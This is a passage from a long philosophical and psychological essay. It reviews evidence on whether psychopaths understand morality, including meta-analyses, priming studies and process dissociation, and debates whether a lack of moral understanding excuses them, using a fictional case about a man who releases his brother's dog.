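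Kohlberg studied the reasons people give for their moral judgments. In his most famous case, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. One person might say that Heinz shouldn't steal it because he could go to jail, another that he should because a good husband would, and a third that he should because a human life matters more than property. Kohlberg placed these reasons at successively higher stages of moral development, whether or not the person thought Heinz should steal the drug. The questionnaires in the meta-analysis have people rank such reasons by importance, and people who put the principled ones first score well.

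Across both kinds of task, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in the results. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and a statistically insignificant 0.10 for moral reasoning. Results varied widely between studies. In one older study, psychopaths scored higher than other people on Kohlberg's own interview.

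These figures may still overstate the problem. The average correlation was 0.18 in the 20 published samples and 0.03 in the seven unpublished ones. The gap fell just short of statistical significance, but it is what we would expect if researchers tend to leave null results unpublished. And in the dilemmas, the "unusual" answer was the utilitarian one, which saves the most lives. Many moral philosophers would give that answer after long reflection. A psychopath who says he would push the man might lack a normal aversion to killing, but his answer doesn't show that he fails to understand why killing is wrong.

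The reasons people rank on the Kohlberg questionnaires are more relevant to step 1. On one measure of principled reasoning, people higher in psychopathy scored lower, with a correlation of −0.22 across five samples. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) found something similar among 191 undergraduates. Those with more selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes gave less priority to principled reasons, and the correlation of −0.29 hardly changed when the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. But another questionnaire scale, which measures coldheartedness, showed no significant relationship with moral reasoning. A preference for self-interested reasons is also ambiguous, because a student who ranks "Heinz might go to jail" near the top may not see the force of the better reasons, or he may see it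 and be telling the researchers honestly what would sway him.

Marshall and colleagues also pooled a smaller set of studies that asked people which concerns matter to their moral judgments. People higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26, and somewhat less to fairness, purity and authority. The researchers compare this to having different moral taste buds and are reluctant to call it a deficit. The difference looks more important for step 1, because someone who says that another person's suffering has little bearing on whether an act is wrong is saying, in a mild way, that he doesn't appreciate the wrongness of hurting people. But the correlation is modest, so many people with psychopathic traits must care about harm as much as anyone.

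*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study of whether people with psychopathic traits misread society's standards or hold different standards of their own. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If psychopathic traits only made people worse at judging what society thinks, the traits should have been related to the answers to both questions in the same way. The results suggested that people with these traits do both. This is some evidence against the picture of a psychopath as someone who knows exactly what other people think and merely doesn't share their views.

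### Tests that do not rely on what people say

All the results so far come from answers that people had time to think about. A psychopath who knew moral rules without understanding them would probably do well on most of these tests, so doing well can't show that he understands the rules. Researchers have therefore looked for reactions that happen too quickly for people to fake them.

In 1988, Robert Hare and colleagues showed people three words at a time, such as "foolish", "shallow" and "deep", and asked which two were closest in meaning. Most people in the comparison group paired "foolish" with "shallow", because both are unflattering. Psychopaths tended to pair "shallow" with "deep", because they are opposites. The psychopaths knew what all three words meant, but the words' emotional tone seemed to matter less to them.

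*They know the words, but not the music* (Blair, Richell and colleagues, 2006) compared the reaction times of prisoners in England who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with those of a comparison group who scored 20 or less. In each trial, a word such as "song" or "bomb" appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the prisoner then had to classify a second word as positive or negative as quickly as possible. People normally answer faster if the two words have the same emotional tone, an effect called affective priming. A similar task used animals, fruits and vegetables to measure semantic priming, which depends on ordinary meaning. The table shows how much faster each group answered when the words matched than when they clashed.

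| Second word | Comparison prisoners | Psychopaths |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 73 ms | 39 ms |
| Negative | 33 ms | −4 ms |
| Animal | 26 ms | 24 ms |

Twenty-four psychopaths and 20 comparison prisoners did the emotional task, and 18 of each did the semantic task. The psychopaths showed significantly less affective priming, and the difference between the groups was of moderate size (a partial eta squared of 0.10, or about a tenth of the variation left over after other effects). Semantic priming for animals was almost identical in the two groups. Neither group showed significant semantic priming for fruit and vegetables, so the evidence of normal semantic processing is a little weaker than the animal result alone suggests.

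The psychopaths classified words as positive or negative about as accurately as the other prisoners, but their automatic emotional response to the words seems to have been weaker. That fits the original sense of the phrase well but is less relevant to the moral one, because classifying a word like "bomb" as negative is not a moral judgment. Reduced priming was also associated about as strongly with antisocial behavior and impulsivity (Factor 2) as with callousness and shallow emotion (Factor 1), with correlations of −0.48 and −0.46. If the task measured the lack of feeling that philosophers have in mind, we would expect a stronger association with Factor 1.

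Brain imaging also suggests that psychopaths may reach the same answers in a different way. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports that people low in psychopathy show more activity around the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when they make moral judgments. People high in psychopathy seem to rely more on frontal areas involved in abstract reasoning and general knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a 2016 study that found a distinctive pattern of brain activity when psychopaths process moral material. These findings don't show that psychopaths lack understanding. Sliwa allows that a person with blunted emotions could compensate by reasoning about morality, and successful compensation might produce the same brain activity.

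### Implicit moral attitudes

Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators set out to test specifically moral reactions. He says they borrowed the idea from research on implicit bias, in which people who sincerely endorse racial equality may still react more negatively to some faces than to others. If people's automatic attitudes can conflict with what they say, a psychopath might say that murder is wrong but have no automatic attitude against it.

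The researchers gave prisoners a sequential priming task and analyzed the results using process dissociation, a method Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to study memory. In a typical moral version, a word such as "murder" flashes on a screen, followed by a second word. The participant has to ignore the first word and say whether the second names something morally wrong. The two words may call for the same answer, as with "murder" and "rape", or for different answers, as with "murder" and "baking". Anyone who reacts strongly to "murder" will be tempted to answer "wrong" for "baking".

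A raw count of mistakes would mix up two things. One person might make few mistakes because "murder" has no pull on him, and another because he feels the pull and resists it. Process dissociation separates them by assuming that a participant succeeds in judging the second word on its merits with some probability *C*, for control. When he fails, he answers as the first word suggests with probability *A*, for automatic. This gives two equations:

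- Correct answers when the words match = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A*
- Mistakes when the words clash = (1 − *C*) × *A*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *C*, which can then be used to find *A*. If Ben is right 90% of the time when the words match and wrong 30% of the time when they clash, his *C* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and his *A* is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. If Carl is right 80% of the time when the words match and wrong 20% of the time when they clash, his *C* is also 0.6, but his *A* is only 0.5, as it would be if he guessed at random whenever control failed. Ben and Carl are equally accurate overall, at 80%, and equally good at controlling their answers, but the first word influences only Ben.

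Process dissociation is useful for studying psychopaths because many of them are impulsive. They might make unusual mistakes because they have less control, and the method can distinguish this from a weaker automatic reaction. The calculation depends on its assumptions, especially that a person has equal control whether the words match or clash, and that he has no general habit of answering "wrong" when in doubt. Researchers can add a separate term for that habit.

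Sinnott-Armstrong reports that words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy. This effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to things that were negative but not immoral. The responses took less than a second, so prisoners could not easily fake them. He concludes that psychopaths lack the implicit moral attitudes that normally accompany moral judgment, and therefore don't appreciate moral wrongs. His account includes no sample size or effect size, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

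Sinnott-Armstrong's results also seem to conflict with those of Blair and colleagues. The psychopaths in Blair's study showed no significant priming for negative words in general, while those in Sinnott-Armstrong's reacted normally to non-moral negative words and abnormally only to moral ones. The tasks and the prisoners were different, so both results could be right. But Blair's results suggest a general emotional deficit that also affects morality, while Sinnott-Armstrong's suggest a deficit specific to morality. Anyone proposing a theory of what psychopaths lack would have to choose between these explanations or show how they fit together.

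The step from implicit attitudes to appreciation is also open to question. A homicide detective who has read the word "murder" every day for thirty years may no longer react to it, but he could still appreciate the wrongness of murder better than most people. The analogy with implicit bias also works against Sinnott-Armstrong. If a committed egalitarian has an automatic bias against some group, few people would say that he doesn't really understand why racism is wrong. They would say that his quick reactions haven't caught up with his understanding. Similarly, a psychopath who has no quick reaction to "murder" need not ignore a murder victim's interests when he has time to think. The missing reaction is better evidence of a lack of appreciation in the psychopath than in the detective, because the psychopath's record often points in the same direction, but then much of the evidence comes from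 the record.

### The skeptics

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argue in *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017) that philosophers have made far too much of this research, picking results that suit a theory and ignoring the ones that don't. According to Wonderly, Jesse Prinz called psychopathy "the perfect test case" for the view that moral development requires emotion, and Shaun Nichols used psychopaths' trouble with the moral/conventional task to argue against the view that morality rests on reason. Philosophers relied heavily on Blair's study of twenty patients. When a larger study with a better design found no overall deficit, the arguments that depended on Blair's finding lost their main support.

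In a 2020 review, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, with Jalava and Griffiths, examined three common claims about people who score high on Hare's checklist: that they are unusually dangerous, that treatment doesn't work on them and that they have no conscience. The reviewers found that the research did not support these claims. Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) extends the criticism to the diagnosis itself. If he is right, people called psychopaths may not share a distinctive moral deficit, and it would be unclear whom step 1 describes.

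Skeptics can also object to the way psychologists measure psychopathy. Marshall and colleagues note in their study of undergraduates that the PCL-R's items on crime and delinquency may inflate the apparent connection between psychopathy and moral deficits, because the checklist already counts immoral behavior as part of the condition. Two people can also get the same total score for different reasons, one for his coldness and the other for his chaotic life.

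Defenders of step 1 can reply that if total scores lump different people together, they may hide a real deficit in the coldest ones. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, lends this some support. Total PCL-R scores had no meaningful relationship with the offenders' moral decisions, but the four facets did, in different ways. However, the facet results don't consistently favor step 1. Offenders with greater emotional deficits did worse on Aharoni's sorting task. But Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld describe an unpublished 2007 study of 29 violent offenders in which those with greater emotional deficits appealed to advanced moral reasons *more* often. With so many facets and tasks, some relationships will turn up by chance.

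A better reply is that a good mimic could pass most of the tests that produced null results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld acknowledge that psychopaths may give socially appropriate answers because they have learned the norms, and that hypothetical trolley problems are a poor guide to how people handle real moral conflicts. So the null results don't refute the claim that psychopaths know moral rules without understanding them. But a defender of step 1 who says this can't also cite Blair's 1995 experiment as evidence that psychopaths lack understanding. Failing a verbal test shouldn't count for much if passing one counts for nothing, unless there is some reason to think mimicry would have worked on one test and not the other.

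Adina Roskies takes a middle position. According to Wonderly, she thinks the evidence shows that psychopaths reason differently about moral norms, but that their moral concepts, even if impaired, are plausibly still moral concepts. Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2014 that the evidence on whether psychopaths make moral judgments was inconclusive. The priming results have since made him more confident, but they would not persuade anyone who doubts that a reaction lasting less than a second reveals much about moral understanding.

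### How much of step 1 survives

The claim that psychopaths give correct moral verdicts is well supported. When researchers find differences between psychopaths' verdicts and other people's, the differences are mostly small, and psychopaths don't give wildly mistaken answers about ordinary cases of right and wrong.

Whether they do so without moral understanding depends on what understanding requires. If it requires only Hills's six abilities, the evidence gives little reason to think that psychopaths in general lack it. The best evidence that they lack it is their tendency in some studies to explain why acts are wrong by citing rules or self-interest instead of the victims. None of the experiments tested all six abilities. An experiment that varied the details of a case and asked for an explanation each time would be more informative than another set of trolley problems.

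If understanding also requires appreciation, step 1 is more plausible. Psychopaths seem to have weaker automatic reactions to emotional words and perhaps to moral ones, and people with psychopathic traits report giving less weight to harm. The histories of patients like Cleckley's are also hard to explain if those patients gave much weight to other people's interests. Each piece of evidence could have another explanation. The histories, for example, could be due to poor self-control. Together, the evidence makes it likely that some psychopaths have a reduced appreciation of moral wrongs, but it doesn't show that all do, or that any have no appreciation at all.

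Philosophers can still use psychopaths to test step 2 if they specify that they mean people who can say that cruelty is wrong, can probably explain why, and give its victims little or no weight when deciding what to do. Some people with high PCL-R scores probably fit that description, but a score of 30 is not enough to show which ones.

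## Whether a lack of moral understanding excuses psychopaths

Step 2 of the argument says that people who lack moral understanding are not morally responsible. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob, 2017) describes a case that makes this easier to judge. John is a fictional patient with most of the traits on Hare's checklist. After an argument with his brother, he takes the collar off his brother's dog and lets it out, and the dog goes missing. In the paper he is about fourteen when he does this, but suppose he is 23, so that his youth is no excuse. He removes the collar to make the dog harder to return, and he knows that losing it will hurt his brother. If someone asked, he could say that this was wrong and probably explain why. But he doesn't see his brother's grief as a reason not to do it.

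John's brother is furious with him. The usual argument that this fury is misplaced is that it is fair to blame people only if they can recognize moral reasons and act on them. Psychopaths cannot recognize moral reasons, so blaming them is unfair. In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter defends a narrower version of the argument, in which psychopaths cannot recognize the reasons that come from other people's interests, needs and concerns, and so are not responsible for failing to act on those reasons. On this version, John might still be answerable for walking out of a job he himself needed.

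Some philosophers treat it as obvious that psychopaths are exempt from responsibility. R. Jay Wallace put them on a list of "accepted exemptions" and then looked for a theory to explain why they belong there. Baxter says that he and many people he has asked have trouble identifying their intuitions about psychopaths. This uncertainty makes psychopaths a less useful test of step 2, and whether they are excused depends largely on which theory of responsibility is right.

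In 1959 the social scientist Barbara Wootton objected that it was circular to infer a disorder from a person's wrongdoing and then use the disorder to excuse the wrongdoing. Baxter replies that Hare's checklist does not depend on a criminal record. This is overstated, because juvenile delinquency and criminal versatility are both on the list. But the argument for exemption relies on traits such as callousness and shallow emotion, which an assessor can find in someone who has never broken the law.

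### Resentment and the objective attitude

If someone steps on a man's hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if she had done it out of contempt, but he will resent only the contempt. Strawson built his account of responsibility on ordinary observations like this. He called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference other people show us. They rest on a demand that others treat us with some regard. When we feel indignation, we make the same demand on behalf of someone else, and when we feel guilt, we make it of ourselves.

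If the wind had blown the gate open, John would have an excuse. His brother could still demand regard from him while accepting that he had shown no lack of it this time. Exempting John would mean giving up that demand and taking the objective attitude toward him. On Strawson's account, his brother could still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but could not resent or forgive him. He could fight with John but not quarrel with him, and he could only pretend to reason with him.

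Strawson thought this attitude suited, among others, a person "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", meaning someone who cannot feel guilt, remorse or obligation. That sounds very like a psychopath. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, reports that philosophers in this tradition consider psychopaths blameless.

But people who deal with psychopaths often do resent them, and Strawson's description of when people give up resentment doesn't establish when they should. Ramplin and Ayob point out that John seems so normal that learning about his deficits would probably soften his brother's anger only a little. They also suggest that other people's anger helped teach John whatever rules he has, and that psychopaths could develop morally only if others included them in the moral community. Strawson similarly said that parents reproach young children partly as a rehearsal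 for when the children can answer for what they do. Most children reach that point, but it is disputed whether psychopaths can. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, finds no good evidence that any treatment works, while Larsen and his colleagues think the research doesn't justify this pessimism. Even if reproaching John did him good, that would be a reason to reproach him whether or not he deserved it.

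### Responsiveness to reasons

Wallace's own theory, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), supplies the justification that Strawson left out. He argues that holding someone responsible means holding him to a moral demand, which is fair only if he has the power to grasp the reasons behind the demand and to control his behavior accordingly. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a related account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which divides responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

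Nobody responds to reasons perfectly, so these theories have to say how much responsiveness is enough. Brink distinguishes three grades:

- **Strong:** whenever there is sufficient reason to do something, the person recognizes it and acts on it.
- **Moderate:** he regularly does so.
- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which he would do so.

Responsibility can't require strong responsiveness to reasons, because anyone who had it would never do wrong, so no wrongdoer would be responsible. Weak responsiveness seems insufficient, because an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only if it were on fire has it, yet it would be harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. Brink therefore requires moderate responsiveness both in recognizing reasons and in acting on them. Fischer and Ravizza require it only for recognition and accept weak responsiveness for action.

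All of these philosophers care about whether a person has the ability to gain moral understanding, even if he doesn't use it. Suppose an ordinary man loses his temper and lets his brother's dog out without thinking about how his brother will feel. At that moment he doesn't grasp why it is wrong, but he could have if he had stopped to think, and few people would excuse him. So step 2 is too broad. The appeal to fairness supports exempting people who are *unable* to gain moral understanding, not everyone who lacks it. This makes the argument harder to apply to psychopaths, because most of the experiments measured how they respond without establishing what they are incapable of.

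Baxter compares the psychopath with a man with a paranoid delusion who attacks a stranger he takes for a hostile alien. The stranger's innocence is an excellent reason to leave him alone, but the deluded man cannot respond to it. John has no such false beliefs about his brother or the dog. He just isn't concerned about them. Baxter (2017) concedes in *Valuing Others* that a lack of concern is not in itself an excuse. John would be exempt if he were unable to see that his brother's grief is a reason at all.

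### Are psychopaths blind to moral reasons?

The philosopher Antony Duff argued in 1977 that a lack of moral understanding does excuse psychopaths. As Ramplin and Ayob explain the idea, a psychopath lacks what he would need to take part in moral life, much as a color-blind person can't take part fully in talk about colors. Arguing with John would not give him what he lacks. He uses his girlfriends for money and lodging but expects other people to treat him fairly. John Deigh pointed out that this is inconsistent only if John regards other people's situations as relevantly like his own, and he doesn't. Deigh therefore thought of the psychopath as morally immature rather than irrational.

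According to Brink, Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett (2004) gave the fullest defense of the claim that psychopaths lack moral understanding. Empathy normally alerts people to the harm they are doing, and fear of consequences helps them learn what they must not do, but psychopaths are short of both. Fine and Kennett also cited Blair's finding that psychopaths failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs.

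Levy relied on the same finding in a 2007 paper and drew a stronger conclusion from it. At that stage he thought a psychopath who sees moral rules as mere conventions deserved only as much blame as someone who breaks a trivial convention, such as a rule of fashion. The blame people usually get for breaking conventions would be too much, because many conventions have moral backing that a psychopath also fails to understand. Jumping a queue, for example, is wrong partly because other people have planned around the rule and will be upset. Anyone who can't see why that distress matters will miss most of the reason for queuing.

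Later experiments cast doubt on Blair's finding, and Baxter doesn't rely on it. He thinks psychopaths can't see anyone but themselves as a source of value. People learn to see things as valuable partly through their emotions, and empathy has a special role in learning to see other people that way, so someone with severe deficits in both never does. Baxter limits this claim to "hardcore" psychopaths, those with the most severe deficits. He also holds that moral reasons still apply to them. A wolf that killed the dog would have had no reason to spare it, but John had a reason to leave the gate shut, even if he was unable to recognize it. Exempting him from blame therefore doesn't imply that what he did was all right.

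Brink argues that the comparison with color-blindness counts against excusing psychopaths. A driver who can't tell red from green has no excuse for running a red light, because he can see that the top light is on. Similarly, someone who never feels another person's pain can still learn that injuries are harmful and wrong, if necessary by taking other people's word for it. This may take him more effort, but many people find it harder than others to behave well, and we usually excuse them only if it is so hard that they have no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Brink adds that psychopaths rank the seriousness of crimes much as other people do. He concludes that they probably have the knowledge that responsibility requires, at least for the basic morality of honesty, restraint and fair play.

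Unlike John, the color-blind driver knows what traffic lights are for and doesn't want to crash, so once he has worked out that the light is red, he has a reason to stop and can recognize it as a reason. John can work out that people call an act wrong, but to him this is only a fact about what they will say. Brink's argument shows that psychopaths can identify wrongs without empathy, but not that they can appreciate them. Brink doubts that responsibility requires much more than identifying wrongs. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it also requires appreciating them, and psychopaths' inability to do so is his main reason for not holding them accountable.

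John might instead have an excuse if he recognized moral reasons but couldn't act on them. Brink takes this possibility more seriously, since psychopaths are impulsive and often ruin their own lives for very little. But they tend to behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching, which suggests that they could often control themselves but don't bother. John also had enough control to remove a collar before opening a gate.

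### Finlay's objection to Shoemaker

David Shoemaker reached the same conclusion as Baxter with a shorter argument. He argues that psychopaths have an emotional deficit, that this deficit makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that people who are insensitive to moral reasons are not morally responsible. Finlay objects that the argument works only if its key terms change meaning partway through.

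"Emotional deficit" could mean that John doesn't share his brother's grief or that he doesn't understand it. "Insensitive" could mean that he is unmoved by moral reasons or unaware of them. Shoemaker says that psychopaths can identify other people's feelings but don't share them. That would explain why John is unmoved, but Finlay thinks it would be too easy to escape blame if being unmoved were an excuse. Being unaware of moral reasons is a better excuse, but if John understands his brother's grief, it is hard to see why he would be unaware of the reasons it provides.

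Shoemaker could reply that recognizing a reason means giving it weight when deciding what to do, so John fails to recognize the reason if he gives it none. Finlay thinks the evidence rules this out, because psychopaths defer to other people's standards when they judge acts right or wrong. If they also understood other people's emotions, their answers in Blair's experiment should have been more accurate. In correspondence, Shoemaker accepted that they might lack some understanding. A psychopath might know which emotions people are having but not what those emotions feel like, just as someone blind from birth can know that grass is green but not what green looks like.

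Finlay was writing before Aharoni and colleagues published their sorting study, whose overall result suggests that psychopaths can defer accurately after all. If they can, this fits Shoemaker's original picture, in which psychopaths understand other people's feelings and reproduce other people's verdicts but give none of it any weight. That would answer the charge that Shoemaker has the psychology wrong, but not the complaint that giving moral reasons no weight is a poor excuse.

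Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on what it is to recognize a reason, which is a metaethical question. In *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, a reply to Levy's 2007 paper, Matravers doubted that anyone could settle whether psychopaths are responsible without metaethics, and this dispute suggests he was right.

### Levy's argument from content

In his 2014 paper Levy tried to avoid the question of what psychopaths know. Even if they know what morality requires, he argued, their acts don't have the kind of content that would justify full blame. The argument goes as follows:

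1. The blame that an act deserves depends partly on its moral content.
2. An act's content depends on what the person intends, and on the facts he is aware of and takes to be potentially relevant to what he is doing.
3. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, an act has the most moral content when the person is responding to moral reasons. It has less when he is aware of moral reasons and disregards them, and least when he doesn't register them even as something to set aside.
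4. A psychopath may know that he is causing distress, but he doesn't register it as a moral reason.
5. His acts therefore have little moral content, and he deserves correspondingly little blame.

To support this, Levy returns to the anthropologist who knows a community's rules without accepting them. If she breaks one, she may upset her hosts, but leaving that aside, her act reveals very little about her moral attitudes, because to her the rule was only something other people believed. Levy thinks this is how psychopaths break all rules against causing distress. He imagines a psychopath in a slaveholding society who fails to help his neighbors hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath breaks a rule that his neighbors regard as moral, but he does not defy any real moral reason. Levy says that when the same man breaks a genuine moral rule, his situation looks no different to him.

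The two situations are alike only in what the man thinks about the rules. A man who stays at home during a slave hunt hurts nobody, whereas John knows that he is hurting his brother when he lets the dog out, and he means to. Levy grants that a psychopath may deliberately ignore the distress he causes, but insists that he isn't ignoring it *as* a moral reason. That is true, but it is debatable whether this should make much difference to John's brother.

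Levy also has an independent argument that psychopaths can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. Killing a person is worse than killing most animals because it cuts short the plans and projects that make up a life. He argues that understanding this requires "mental time travel", the ability to relive your own past and imagine your own future from the inside. Some psychopaths seem to be bad at it. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified for any of them. Another said that he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy thinks that if he really can't see much difference between a person and a bug, we should not blame him as we would someone who can.

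Part of the evidence for this is indirect, since one of the studies Levy cites used questionnaires and did not focus on psychopaths. Planning badly is also weak evidence that someone doesn't understand that other people have plans. For example, a swindler who takes a widow's savings has usually asked her what she was saving for. Levy allows that the argument may apply only to lower-functioning psychopaths, since those who succeed in business seem able to pursue long-term plans. He also says that he assumes rather than proves that blame should depend on moral content.

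### The case for blaming psychopaths

The philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert accept that blame responds to the attitude an act expresses, and they think John's attitude is bad enough to warrant it. Talbert gives the argument in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021). John can weigh reasons, and does so whenever he decides whom to exploit and how. When he opens the gate, he implicitly judges that his brother's grief is no reason to keep it shut. He doesn't need the concept of moral wrongness to make this judgment, and it is plainly insulting because it treats his brother's interests, which matter morally, as if they counted for nothing.

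Talbert asks us to imagine two people who each injure someone because it helps them get what they want. Neither thinks about whether it is justified. The first could have seen that it was wrong, but didn't think of it. The second is a psychopath and couldn't have thought of it, at least not in a way he would have taken seriously. They knew the same things about what they were doing and had the same motives. Talbert doesn't think the first person's unused ability to see the wrong can explain why only that person's victim should feel resentment.

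The natural reply is that people can't reject a reason they can't recognize. Gary Watson illustrated the problem with a simple imaginary creature he called Psychlops, which can judge that something is tasty and that this is a reason to eat it, but can't make any other kind of practical judgment. If Psychlops eats a man, nobody would call it malicious, even if one could say it has "judged" that his death doesn't matter. Dana Nelkin concludes that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting him, since Psychlops doesn't respect the man it eats but doesn't hold him in contempt either.

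Talbert answers that a psychopath is much less alien than Psychlops. He weighs reasons in every area of human life, and he lives among other people as a colleague, relative or rival. As Watson noted, he can also oppose other people's aims because they are theirs. This answer works well for John, who took off the collar to hurt his brother, a motive Psychlops could never have had. It is less convincing for the man in Robert Hare's story who robbed a gas station because he had left his wallet at home. He had nothing against the attendant, who was simply in his way. He was far cleverer than Psychlops, but it isn't clear that this turns his lack of respect for the attendant into contempt.

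Finlay also thinks psychopaths may be morally responsible. He sketches a view on which a person is blameworthy if he acts intentionally, knows the facts that make his act wrong and has no false beliefs that would excuse him. John meets these conditions, though a psychopath who didn't realize he was upsetting anyone would not. Finlay means only that it can be appropriate to judge the psychopath's act wrong and his character bad. He thinks it might still be unjust to punish the psychopath.

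### Attributability without accountability

Finlay's distinction between judging someone's character and punishing him resembles one that Watson made famous. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses his character, and he is accountable for it when blame, resentment or punishment is fitting. Watson holds that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them but that they are not accountable for it. Holding someone accountable involves addressing a moral demand to him, and Watson thinks this makes sense only if that person can recognize others, and be recognized by them, as people who can make such demands. On this view, John's brother can rightly call him cruel and refuse to see him again, but resentment is out of place. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise thinks psychopaths' acts are clearly attributable to them but that they are not accountable.

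Ferzan (2015), in *If We Shouldn't Punish Psychopaths, May We Still Blame Them*, credits Nelkin with distinguishing judgments about people that our intuitions may confuse. For example, a man may feel certain that his psychopathic brother is to blame when he is actually certain that his brother is cruel or dangerous. This confusion explains why people find it so hard to decide what they think about psychopaths.

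Being unable to understand a demand may not always excuse someone. A slave owner's upbringing might leave him unable to see that enslaved people have any claims on him. No argument or appeal from them would persuade him, yet most of us would think they had every right to resent him. Watson could reply that the slave owner understands moral demands from people he considers his equals, while a psychopath doesn't understand them from anyone. But that would be little comfort to the people he enslaved, and it makes his accountability to them depend on how he treats others.

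Another compromise is to reduce the blame. Ramplin and Ayob call this the mitigating view and report that it appeals more to clinicians and courts, while philosophers tend to prefer full exemption. John knows what he is doing, he isn't deluded and nothing compels him. He also seems to understand that some wrongs are worse than others, or he wouldn't have bothered with the collar. The philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed patients with psychopathy in a high-security hospital and found that they had a morality of fairness and rights, though it came from rules and authority rather than empathy. On the mitigating view, this partial understanding makes them partly responsible.

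Defenders of exemption reply that someone can know any number of facts without grasping their moral importance at all. They seem right about anyone who gives other people's interests no weight. But psychopathy is a matter of degree, and many people with high scores probably give others' interests some weight, though much less than they should. For them, reduced blame makes more sense than full blame or none. Levy agrees, and thinks that some psychopaths may deserve no blame, while others deserve more the better they can plan and understand harm.

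### Whether a psychopath can be cruel

Watson, Scanlon and Talbert all assume that psychopaths can be cruel. Nelkin denied this in 2015, arguing from an analogy with kindness. As Talbert reports it, she imagines a psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and watching other people enjoy themselves. He may even like cheering them up, but he doesn't do it for their sake, because their interests give him no reasons to act. He enjoys their pleasure the way he enjoys a car chase. Nelkin says this man isn't kind, however much good he does. If kindness and cruelty are symmetrical, a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel either. Cruelty would require a further judgment, such as that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop, and psychopaths can't make such judgments.

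Talbert first changes the example so that the friendly psychopath enjoys poetry, opera and wine with dinner, and loves sharing them. He still doesn't act out of love, but he is drawn to things that really are good for people, and it would be natural to feel something like gratitude to him. When a stranger helps us and says "no need to thank me, it was my pleasure", we don't usually take back our thanks, even if we believe him. If we can be grateful to someone who is drawn to what is good without thinking of it in moral terms, it seems that we can also resent someone who is drawn to what is bad in the same way.

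The parallel is imperfect, because the stranger who enjoys helping us presumably also cares whether we are all right, and we may be grateful only because we assume he does. If we learned that he would have enjoyed watching us struggle just as much, we might be glad of the help but not grateful to him.

Whether John's brother can properly resent him also depends on what resentment is. Talbert assumes, as many philosophers do, that emotions represent their objects, and that resentment is fitting only if it represents its object accurately. Resentment might involve the thought that someone mistreated me and could have recognized the moral reasons not to, which would be false of John if he is blind to those reasons. Or it might involve only the thought that someone mistreated me intentionally and without justification, which would be true of him. Talbert favors the second account. He adds that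 even if resentment requires the first thought, a closely related emotion probably doesn't, and feeling that emotion would be very similar to blaming someone. But if part of the point of resentment is to demand an answer, as Watson believes, then the related emotion leaves out something important.

Talbert's best argument concerns the difference between being able to understand something and actually understanding it. Nelkin says that cruelty requires a kind of indifference that is possible "only when one is aware of something and still does not care". But the ordinary man who let a dog out in a temper wasn't aware that he was ignoring a moral reason, though he was able to be. If cruelty requires knowingly rejecting a moral reason, he isn't cruel either, and neither are many other people who do wrong without thinking. Gideon Rosen has defended a similar view, that people are blameworthy only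 if they knowingly did wrong, either now or at some earlier point that explains their present ignorance, and that we can rarely be confident that they did. Talbert thinks this excuses far too many people.

Levy faces a similar difficulty, because a thoughtless wrongdoer doesn't seem to register moral reasons any more than a psychopath does. He has a partial answer, because he counts facts that a person is "dispositionally" aware of, meaning roughly that the person would acknowledge them if the question came up. This covers an ordinary man who knows that his brother's feelings matter but isn't thinking about them, though not someone who could have noticed that they matter but never has.

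Nelkin can concede that an unused ability doesn't make an act more contemptuous and still think that the ability affects whether blame is fair. The ordinary man could have seen why he should leave the gate shut, so it is reasonable to blame him for failing to see it. If John could not have seen it, blaming him for that failure is like blaming him for a disability. Talbert's argument is therefore strong against the claim that cruelty requires moral understanding, but weaker against the original argument for exemption, which does not depend on that claim.

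The remaining disagreement is about blame. If blaming John means holding him to a demand, it is unfair when he couldn't have understood the demand, and step 2 is true of people who are unable to gain moral understanding. If blaming him means responding to the attitude he showed, his inability doesn't matter and step 2 is false. The fairness view seems stronger where blame brings punishment or other hardship, because John then has something to complain about. His brother's resentment is much less obviously unfair to him. The table gives each theory's verdict on someone like John.

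| Theory | What it requires for blame | Verdict on the psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | A place in ordinary human relationships, which takes some moral sense | Exempt if he has no moral sense at all |
| Wallace; Fischer and Ravizza | The ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them | Exempt if he can't recognize them |
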